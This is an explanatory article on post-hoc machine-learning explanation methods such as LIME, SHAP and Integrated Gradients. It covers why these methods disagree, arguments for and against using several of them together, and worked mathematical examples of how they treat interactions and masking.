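# Using and choosing among several post-hoc explanation methods in machine learning

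## What post-hoc explanation methods do, and what it means to use several

A post-hoc explanation method describes why an already trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are among the best known of many such methods, which often give different accounts of the same output. Pluralism is the view that people should use several methods together, or choose among them by task, and should trust none for every purpose. In interview studies, most practitioners already used more than one.

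Explanation methods are needed because a good test score does not show what a model relies on. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words and trained a second version, which scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing between the two by test accuracy would therefore have meant picking the version that did worse on the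 web pages.

One can read the coefficients of a linear model or follow the splits of a small decision tree, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, call such models interpretable by design. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A forest of a thousand trees or a deep neural network is too large to read in this way, so a post-hoc method approximates it with something simpler, and the approximation can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat interpretability by design as a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that determine how much each part of the text counts. Researchers had taken these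 weights for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output.

### How the methods work

Most post-hoc explanation methods produce a feature attribution, which scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) by its influence on the output. One family of methods computes the scores from derivatives, and the other alters the input and measures how the output changes.

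The simplest gradient-based method is the gradient itself. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to every pixel. A large derivative marks a pixel where a very small change would move the score a lot. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

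The gradient of a deep network can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person, which leaves the resulting map speckled. To reduce this, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this many times and average the results. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. They also point out that multiplying the gradient by the input always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero, so if 0 encodes black, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the explanation.

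Integrated Gradients addresses a more serious fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, and so is Gradient × Input, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their method starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the feature being absent (for images, often a black one), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the derivatives on the way:

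IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in output. The feature scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Perturbation-based methods don't use derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) applied one such method, occlusion, to photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class. When the square covered a pomeranian's face but not a nearby ball, the classifier's top answer changed to "tennis ball".

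LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a single input, by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. When features interact, the order matters, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Exact calculation usually takes too much computation. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values for any model with a weighted regression. There are also faster variants for particular model classes. *Coalitional strategies for efficient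 individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for tree-based models and DeepSHAP for neural networks.

Permutation importance works on a whole dataset. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows.

Two other kinds of explanation contain no scores. A counterfactual example describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they note that several counterfactuals may help more than the closest one, since people can change some of their circumstances and not others. Surrogate rules are a small decision tree or a list of if-then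 rules fitted to the model's outputs. The usual check is fidelity, the share of the model's decisions that the rules reproduce.

Permutation importance is a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Surrogate rules can be global or cover only the neighbourhood of one case. The other methods are local and explain one prediction at a time, although users often average local scores over many cases to get a global picture. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature may matter a great deal across the dataset but hardly at all for a particular case.

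The type of model also limits the choice of method. The gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all need useful derivatives, which an ensemble of decision trees lacks. Its output is constant between split points and jumps at them, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The gradient would score every feature zero, and Integrated Gradients scores would sum to zero even when the output changed along the path. Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, permutation importance, counterfactual examples and surrogate rules only require running the model on chosen inputs, so they work on both tree ensembles and networks. Running time varies with the model. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest with LIME, and around ten minutes for a large image network.

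### Two correct answers about one linear function

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, the function f = 2a + b equals 7 at a = 1, b = 5. Its gradient there is (2, 1), which ranks a first. With zero as the baseline, Gradient × Input is (2, 5), which ranks b first.

Both results are exact. Adding one unit to a raises the output by 2, while adding one unit to b raises it by 1, so the output is more sensitive to a. But b contributed more, since it supplied 5 of the total of 7 and a supplied 2. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same point with money in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose someone puts $100,000 in an investment that multiplies it by 1.05 and $1,000 in one that multiplies it by 10. An extra dollar would return more in the second investment, but the first supplied $105,000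 of the final $115,000.

The flip occurs even though the model is linear. Most of the attribution methods give the same scores on a linear function, and Occlusion and Integrated Gradients also give (2, 5) here. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that, on a linear model, every attribution method that satisfies three standard axioms, including completeness, equals Gradient × Input. The plain gradient differs because its scores aren't meant to add up to the output.

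Scores also depend on the baseline. SHAP normally compares a feature with its average in the data, and for a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If a averages 0 and b averages 6, a still scores 2, but b scores −1 because its value of 5 is below average and pulls the output down. A counterfactual instead describes a change to the inputs that would alter the outcome. If a lender approves anyone whose f reaches 8, the applicant could be approved by raising a by a half or b by one.

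So even for this function, a request for "the most important feature" is incomplete unless the person specifies what kind of importance they want, and compared with what. This remains true even though *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight of the common methods in one mathematical framework.

### Four things that "using several methods" can mean

Advice to use more than one method can mean at least four practices, and an argument for one may not support the others.

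People may use different methods to answer different questions. According to Wachter and colleagues, a person affected by a decision may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change next time. A counterfactual suits the last aim. A developer who wants to know which features a model uses needs an attribution, and one who wants to know which features its accuracy depends on needs permutation importance. The results can differ widely without conflicting, because the methods answer different questions. For example, a model that has memorised noise may use a feature heavily, so that the feature has large SHAP values, even though shuffling it in fresh data does not reduce accuracy.

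Cross-checking applies several methods to the same question. Chen and colleagues recommend this to biologists, along with varying the settings of each method. One of their examples is Enformer, a network that predicts gene expression from DNA, whose developers looked for the important regulatory stretches with attention scores, gradients and perturbation-based scores. Researchers who cross-check hope that agreement will justify more confidence and that they can investigate any conflict further. This works only if the methods estimate the same quantity. On 2a + b, a cross-check between the gradient and Gradient × Input would show a conflict even though neither method is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods share a flaw.

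Merging turns several explanations into one, for instance by averaging their scores or ranks. The average of (2, 1) and (2, 5) is (2, 3), which measures neither sensitivity nor contribution. Merging is easier to defend when the explanations are noisy estimates of the same quantity. SmoothGrad averages many gradients for this reason, though it stays within a single method. Explanations can also be combined without arithmetic. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses highlighted parts of the input to help generate a written explanation, hoping to keep the strengths of both forms.

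Selecting also begins with several candidate explanations of the same output, but keeps one and discards the rest. The end user may never learn that there were others. Which explanation is kept depends on the criterion. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well each kind of surrogate, linear or otherwise, reproduces the model's outputs on the altered copies, and keeping the kind that does best. According to Han and colleagues, practitioners often fall back on personal preference.

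### Faithfulness and plausibility

Personal preference is a poor criterion because an explanation can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome, because the judge then acts on reasons the model never used.

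Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, yet the highlights would have no connection with how the model works. Sun accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a separate quality from the other two.

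Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so almost every method fails on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method could then be faithful enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. People could choose methods by task, provided that someone can measure the difference in faithfulness.

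"Posting" and "Host" are implausible reasons for the newsgroup classifier to assign a text to atheism, but highlighting them revealed that the classifier was faulty. If another method had highlighted "God" and "church" instead, a user who chose the more plausible explanation would have kept the faulty classifier.

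## Conceptual arguments for and against relying on more than one method

The three main arguments for relying on more than one method are that people use the word "explanation" for several different things, that the right method depends on what the explanation is for, and that agreement between methods is evidence. The first two are reasons to have several methods available, but only the third is a reason to run several of them on the same question.

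### Several things called explanation

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation by whether they concern a particular case or a general pattern, and whether they describe the inside of the model or the people around it.

| Type | What it explains | Yao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | What in the model produced a particular output | Saliency maps (which mark influential pixels), LIME, Shapley values |
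| Explication | An output, in terms that a particular person can understand | Interface design, "what-if" tools, a scale for rating how understandable explanations are |
| Expectation | How the model behaves in general | Interpretable models, robustness, removing bias from datasets |
| Role | Whether the model's use is justified in its social setting | Human review, risk mitigation, regulation |

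Each type of explanation has its own standard of success because each should help someone change something different. A diagnostic explanation should identify what to alter to change the output, while an explication should improve someone's understanding. Yao compares this with investigating a wrong prescription. Confirming that the prescriber was a qualified doctor establishes that they were entitled to prescribe, but the investigator must still find out whether they misjudged the case or used a faulty test.

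The types also depend on one another. For example, an explication may be plausible but unfaithful unless it rests on an accurate diagnostic explanation.

This is a good argument for using different kinds of explanation, but it gives little support for cross-checking one method against another. Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values all belong to the diagnostic type, so the taxonomy gives no reason to use them together. Many of its other entries, such as regulation, aren't post-hoc explanation methods. An argument for using two attribution methods needs a finer distinction, like the one between sensitivity and contribution that separated the gradient from Gradient × Input in the 2a + b example.

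*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. It argues that different people need different properties from an explanation and that no single method satisfies everyone, and it considers this a flaw in the whole post-hoc approach. But this is a flaw only if one method has to serve everybody, which pluralists deny.

### The purpose decides the method

If an explanation is a means to an end, judging a method requires specifying what needs explaining, to whom and why. Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This is exactly true of the model, so it may be enough to contest the decision, but it may not be enough to get a loan next year. The applicant might raise their income by changing jobs, and the model might then lower their score for having a new employer.

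*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) defines a model as explainable to an audience, for a given purpose, to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires. For example, a person may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh in it but not well enough to repair it.

Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within 12 months of a brain injury. The model is a linear function of nine features drawn from brain scans and clinical records, and it was 88% accurate on patients outside its training data. Neuroscientists can easily compare the model with earlier research because it is simple and its features correspond to familiar brain regions and connections. Nyrup and Robinson consider it highly explainable for that purpose.

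A physician deciding whether to adopt the model in a hospital with different patients is worse off, because they need to know whether the same correlations will hold there, and neuroscientists can't yet fully answer that. For instance, depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty all affect baseline activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on. A clinician who has to weigh the prediction against a blood test also lacks information about how the biological processes behind the two are related.

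Running LIME or SHAP on this model would not help the physician or the clinician. Anyone can already read its nine coefficients, and no explanation method can extract the missing knowledge about the brain from the model. The argument from purpose therefore sometimes supports using no further method. Nyrup and Robinson say it can be better to simplify the system or train its users.

One objection is that if the purpose of an explanation sets the standard for judging it, anything could count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a coma patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, asking why a model predicts that the patient will not wake. If the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story, the position of the stars would be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson reply that people almost always want the story to be true as well, and that giving relatives a merely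 coherent one would be open to ethical criticism.

The reply works, but it moves the dispute to the choice of purpose. A company that mainly wants to reassure its customers could choose a plausible but unfaithful method and say that it serves that purpose well. Nyrup and Robinson's framework would make that disagreement explicit without settling it. The updated version, *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), treats explaining as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. On this view, the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits people's goals, tools and circumstances, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness.

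### When agreement counts as evidence

Several methods may suit even a precise purpose. The natural next step is to run more than one and see whether they agree. A small invented example shows how informative that comparison is.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a feature matters to a model. A method flags the feature with probability 0.8 if it matters and 0.3 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, one flag raises the probability that the feature matters to

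0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

Now a second method with the same error rates also flags the feature. The result depends on how the two methods' errors are related. If the errors are independent, then once we know whether the feature matters, knowing one method's output doesn't help predict the other's.

| Relation between the two methods | Chance that both flag a feature that matters | Chance that both flag one that doesn't | Probability that the feature matters, given two flags |
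|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.64 | 0.09 | 88% |
| The second copies the first half the time | 0.72 | 0.195 | 79% |
| The second always copies the first | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% |
| Same false alarms, independent misses | 0.64 | 0.30 | 68% |

Adding any number of methods that merely copy the first provides no new evidence. In the last row, the second flag lowers the probability from 73% to 68%, because the second method always repeats the first method's false alarms but confirms its true findings only 80% of the time. So if two methods share a flaw that produces false alarms, their agreement can make a finding slightly less likely to be true than the first flag alone would suggest.

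Disagreement between methods is also informative. If their errors are independent and only one method flags the feature, the probability falls to 43%, which is below its starting value, because at these error rates a missing flag is stronger evidence than a flag.

Nyrup and Robinson make the same point about medical evidence. If a blood enzyme that predicts recovery comes from the same brain activity that the model measures, a positive blood test adds little to a positive prediction, but the two together could justify much more confidence if the enzyme comes from a separate process. Clinicians could test how strongly each pair of indicators is correlated, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so knowing the mechanisms helps.

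An explanation method's formula specifies how it works. LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on the model's outputs for altered inputs, so they may go wrong together if those inputs are unrealistic. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were bound to agree on 2a + b because the function is linear, so their agreement provided no evidence. Mathematicians have shown that other pairs of methods are near-duplicates too. Using three methods that share their assumptions may therefore provide little more evidence than using one.

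The calculation also assumes that both methods use the same definition of "matters" and that their error rates are known. The 0.8 and 0.3 are made up. Finding real values requires testing the methods on models whose workings are already known.

### Picking the convenient answer

Having several methods also makes it easier to mislead people. When a decision has several possible explanations, whoever provides the explanation can choose the one that benefits them, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. The paper describes strategies providers could use and proposes some ways to limit the risk.

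The same invented error rates show how large the problem could be. Suppose a lender runs five independent methods and wants to hide that its model relies on a certain feature. Each method misses the feature with probability 0.2, so the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the lender would rather blame a harmless feature that plays no part in the decision, each method flags that feature with probability 0.3, so the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

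If a lender tries five explanation methods and reports a favourable one that flags a feature, a reader who believes the lender ran only one method will put the probability that the feature matters at 73%, while a reader who knows about all five should put it at only 55%. Independent errors make agreement between methods informative, but they also give a dishonest provider more results to choose from.

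The usual remedy for this kind of selection is to fix the method before seeing any results, or to publish all the results. Either would remove most of the lender's advantage, if somebody can enforce it. Limiting everyone to one method would still let the lender choose the baseline or other settings. The lender could also choose among many counterfactuals for the same decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) addresses this form of selection. The objection is therefore strong against letting an interested party select an explanation in private, but much weaker against a cross-check whose results are all public.

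### Using an interpretable model instead

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people who make decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment shouldn't be choosing among explanation methods at all. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so the original would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

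Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may misrepresent how the model works. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Three simple rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors.

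Rudin also objects that a black box with an explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot. By that count, someone who adds three explanations has four models to troubleshoot. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

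The claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual describes only a change that would reverse a particular decision, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model with that change. Rudin separately objects that accurate but narrow explanations may leave out too much. For example, one photograph of a dog produced almost the same saliency map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map showed which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but not why one label scored higher than the other.

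The objection's scope depends on whether a good interpretable model exists. Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The case is different for large language models. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but acknowledge that many modern models have no known interpretable form and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

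So the developers of a bail tool can probably avoid choosing among explanation methods, but the developers of a language model can't. Yao adds that even an interpretable model needs diagnostic checks to confirm that it works correctly. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) compares interpretable models and post-hoc explanation in medicine with another strategy, reliabilism, which bases trust on a dependable record of performance rather than on insight into the model.

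### Definitions before more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues instead criticize researchers for developing methods before saying, if they ever do, what the methods are for and how to tell whether they work. LIME, for example, requires the user to choose the size of the neighbourhood around the input, but nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation that choice should control. Researchers have also proposed several tests of faithfulness that measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another.

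They want papers on explanation methods to define a precise objective and make claims that an experiment could refute. The papers should also test faithfulness in a way that suits the objective, describe a concrete use, and evaluate the method with people in the intended setting. They give counterfactuals as an example of a method with a well-defined objective. They aren't asking researchers to pause developing methods, and they accept that practitioners may find existing ones useful, as many in their own survey did.

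Proponents of firm foundations for explanation methods face the objection that existing methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should discard them and explore. They reply that foundations can be clear goals and evaluations for future methods, and need not be theorems about today's. Another objection is that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner. Proponents call this short-sighted because firm principles could bring larger and more lasting gains, though this reply is less convincing for someone who has to debug a model this week.

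The remaining view is that theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and explanation research has no such signal. This is their best reply, and it applies directly to pluralism, because without such a signal a new method adds another answer but no way to tell whether it is better than the old ones.

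Advocates of using several methods can accept most of this argument. Before comparing two attributions, a team could write down what "important" means and what result would prove an explanation wrong. For instance, it could use permutation importance to test a claim that the model's accuracy depends on a certain feature.

### A defence from scientific practice

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximate but argues that scientists can still learn from them. Scientists often use simplified models that they know are partly false. Oh's standard of "bounded factivity" similarly allows an explanation to simplify as long as its users acknowledge the limits within which it holds. On this view, knowledge comes from combining the explanation with expertise and experiments.

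Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of stained pancreas tissue and applied several explanation methods to the models. The best model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the insulin-producing beta cells, which are central to most accounts of the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance from these cells to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

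Measurements confirmed the finding, so it hardly mattered whether the explanation methods agreed. A false lead would have wasted some of the researchers' time. In this kind of work there is a good case for running several methods, since each may suggest a hypothesis that the others miss. But a defendant who has been refused bail can't run a follow-up experiment, so a false explanation may never be corrected.

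Oh also replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is a simplified picture of the world, so it is inconsistent to reject explanations for being simplified. But a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model as well as about the world. If a court instead used a three-rule model, the rules would show exactly how the model reached its prediction, even if they were a poor theory of crime.

Some critics fear that people will read their own beliefs into explanations. Oh answers that human experts are subject to confirmation bias too. That is true, but it doesn't help the pluralist, because a biased reader with several explanations has more chances to find one that fits what they already believe.

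The defence covers only supervised models that were built for science and that researchers can freely inspect, which excludes COMPAS and generative models. It relies mainly on the diabetes study. Bounded factivity also has no measurable criteria yet, as Oh concedes. Two researchers could therefore accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether a particular explanation is accurate enough to use.

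## Mathematical results on why methods disagree about the same model

Mathematical work suggests that much of the disagreement among methods has causes other than faults in some of them, so finding the best method and dropping the rest may not be the right response. In one account, an explanation is a simple model fitted near the input, and methods disagree because they fit it differently. In another, the explained model's output is divided into the effects of single features and of combinations, and methods disagree because they handle combinations and absent features differently.

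### Eight methods as one fitting problem

Han and colleagues generalise the idea behind LIME. To explain a model f at an input x₀, one picks a class G of simple models, alters x₀ in many ways, and finds the simple model that best matches f on the altered inputs:

g* = argmin_{g ∈ G} E_{ξ∼Z} [ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random alteration drawn from the distribution Z, which defines the neighbourhood of x₀. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on an altered input.

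The paper proves that eight methods solve this problem. In all eight, g is linear and its weights are the feature scores, so the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. One of the eight, C-LIME, is a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise to the features instead of switching them off. The last column of the table applies each formula to the one-feature model f(x) = x³ at x = 2, with zero as the baseline.

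| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match | Score for x³ at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ plus Gaussian noise, as its standard deviation σ shrinks to zero | Slope of f | 12 |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ | Slope of f | 12 + 3σ² |
| C-LIME | x₀ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ | Output of f | 12 + 3σ² |
| Integrated Gradients | x₀ times a random number between 0 and 1 | Slope of f | 8 |
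| Gradient × Input | x₀ times a random number between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Slope of f | 24 |
| LIME | x₀ with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness to x₀ | Output of f | 8 |
| Kernel SHAP | x₀ with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Output of f | 8 |
| Occlusion | x₀ with one feature at a time set to zero | Change in the output of f | 8 |

SmoothGrad shows how the proofs work. Its loss is the squared distance between the weights w and the gradient of f at a noisy copy of the input x₀. The mean of a set of values minimizes the average squared distance to them, so the best w is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks, the copies approach x₀ and the average approaches the gradient at x₀. For f(x) = x³ at x₀ = 2, the gradient is 12, and SmoothGrad gives 15 when the noise has standard deviation σ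 = 1 and 12.03 when σ = 0.1.

Integrated Gradients turns into Gradient × Input in a similar way. If the random multiplier lies between a and 1, the score for x³ at x = 2 is 8(1 + a + a²). Setting a = 0 gives the Integrated Gradients score of 8. As a approaches 1, the score rises towards 24, the Gradient × Input score.

C-LIME doesn't compute derivatives, but its scores converge to SmoothGrad's as the number of noisy copies of the input grows. Agreement between the two methods therefore shows only that the user ran them with enough copies.

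### Two families of scores

The eight methods form two families because their weights are in different units. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME perturb each feature by adding to it, so a weight is the change in output per unit of the feature. The other five multiply each feature by a number from 0 to 1, so a weight is the change in output as the feature goes from zero to its actual value. For the model 2a + b at a = 1, b = 5, the first three methods give weights of (2, 1) and the other five give (2, 5).

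This division differs from the usual one between gradient-based and perturbation-based methods. C-LIME is perturbation-based but belongs with the gradient, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input use derivatives but belong with LIME, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion. A team that picked one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method for variety could still choose two from the same family.

Han and colleagues tested the theory on a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 held-out cases, they computed seven methods' scores twice, once with a standard software library and once by solving the fitting problem. The two sets of scores were very similar, and the methods clustered into the two families.

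The framework leaves out some methods, such as DeepLIFT, which can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function and so can't be an approximation of that function. For LIME and Kernel SHAP, the proof mostly restates their definitions.

A larger gap is that the framework doesn't identify which properties of a model make the choice of neighbourhood matter. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem is based on the idea that a straight line can't match a curved function everywhere, but methods in the same family can disagree even about a very simple function. For f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. Kernel SHAP gives each feature ½, because it splits the interaction's contribution equally between them.

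### How methods treat interactions and absent features

Many methods score a feature by removing it and seeing what changes. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows that three choices define any such method: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results into scores. This holds even for methods designed heuristically.

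*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme to analyse disagreement. It studies two of the three choices and keeps the third, the behaviour, fixed, because a score for one prediction and a score for a whole dataset describe different things.

Masking is the operation that removes features. It keeps the features in some set S at their actual values, replaces the rest with values drawn from data, and averages the model's output. Marginal masking draws the replacements from the whole dataset, whatever the values of the kept features. Conditional masking draws them only from cases that match the kept features. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. To find the effect of a floor area of 300 square metres, marginal masking would sometimes pair it with a single room, while conditional masking would use only the room counts of houses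 that size. (A fixed baseline is a simpler option.)

The other operation turns these averages into scores. Let ν(S) be the average output when only the features in S are known. A method can treat interactions in three ways:

- It can ignore them. The score is ν({i}) − ν(∅), the change when feature i becomes known before any other.
- It can count them in full. The score is the change when feature i becomes known after all the others.
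- It can share them among the features involved. The score is the Shapley value, the average change over all possible orders.

To compare the three, Herbinger and colleagues split ν into separate terms:

Δ(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} ν(L)

For two features this is ν({1,2}) − ν({1}) − ν({2}) + ν(∅), the part of the output that appears only when both are known. With more features, Δ(S) is likewise what remains after subtracting the effects of all smaller sets. Each treatment then gives feature i the score

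φ(i) = Δ({i}) + Σ w_S Δ(S),

where the sum runs over every set S that contains i and at least one other feature. The weight w_S is 0 if the method ignores interactions, 1/|S| if it shares them and 1 if it counts them in full.

The theorem on interactions follows by subtraction. If two methods use the same masking,

φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ (w_S¹ − w_S²) Δ(S),

where w_S¹ and w_S² are the two methods' weights. The single-feature term cancels, so the disagreement consists entirely of interaction terms. If those are all zero, the methods must agree.

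### A worked example

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this with the model f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄. X₁ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ is normally distributed around X₃, so it tends to be higher when X₃ is 1 than when it is −1. The other features are independent.

When all four features equal 1, the model outputs 6, compared with an average of 0. If X₁ is revealed first, the expected output doesn't change, because X₂ is as likely to be −1 as 1 and the term 3X₁X₂ averages to 0. If X₁ is revealed last, X₂ is already known to be 1, so the expected output rises by 3. X₁ therefore scores 0 under a method that ignores interactions and 3 under one that counts them in full. A method that shares the interaction equally gives half of it, 1.5, to X₁ and the other half to X₂.

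The dependence between X₃ and X₄ causes a different kind of disagreement. Under marginal masking, X₃ scores 1 and X₄ scores 2, as expected from their coefficients. Under conditional masking, learning that X₃ = 1 also raises the expected value of X₄ from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the expected output, so X₃ scores 3 if it becomes known first. If X₄ = 1 becomes known first, the expected value of X₃ rises to about 0.76, so X₄ scores about 2.76. Conditional masking therefore reverses the ranking and puts X₃ ahead of X₄.

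These are the scores for the whole example, calculated from the definitions:

| Feature and masking | Interactions ignored | Interactions shared | Interactions counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, either masking | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| X₂, either masking | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| X₃, marginal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃, conditional | 3 | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| X₄, marginal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₄, conditional | 2.76 | 1.38 | 0 |

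The conditional scores for X₃ and X₄ change with the treatment of interactions, even though the model simply adds these two features. The theorem concerns interactions in ν, and conditional masking can create them out of correlation alone. Once X₃ is known to be 1, the expected value of X₄ is already 1, so learning that X₄ is in fact 1 adds nothing. (Herbinger and colleagues list the same conditional effect for X₄ whether interactions are ignored or counted in full, but their own definition gives 2(x₄ − x₃) for the full effect, which is 0 here.)

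Another theorem in the paper, on masking, expresses the gap between marginal and conditional scores in terms of the ratio between the two distributions used to draw replacement values. If the features are independent, the distributions are identical and the gap disappears.

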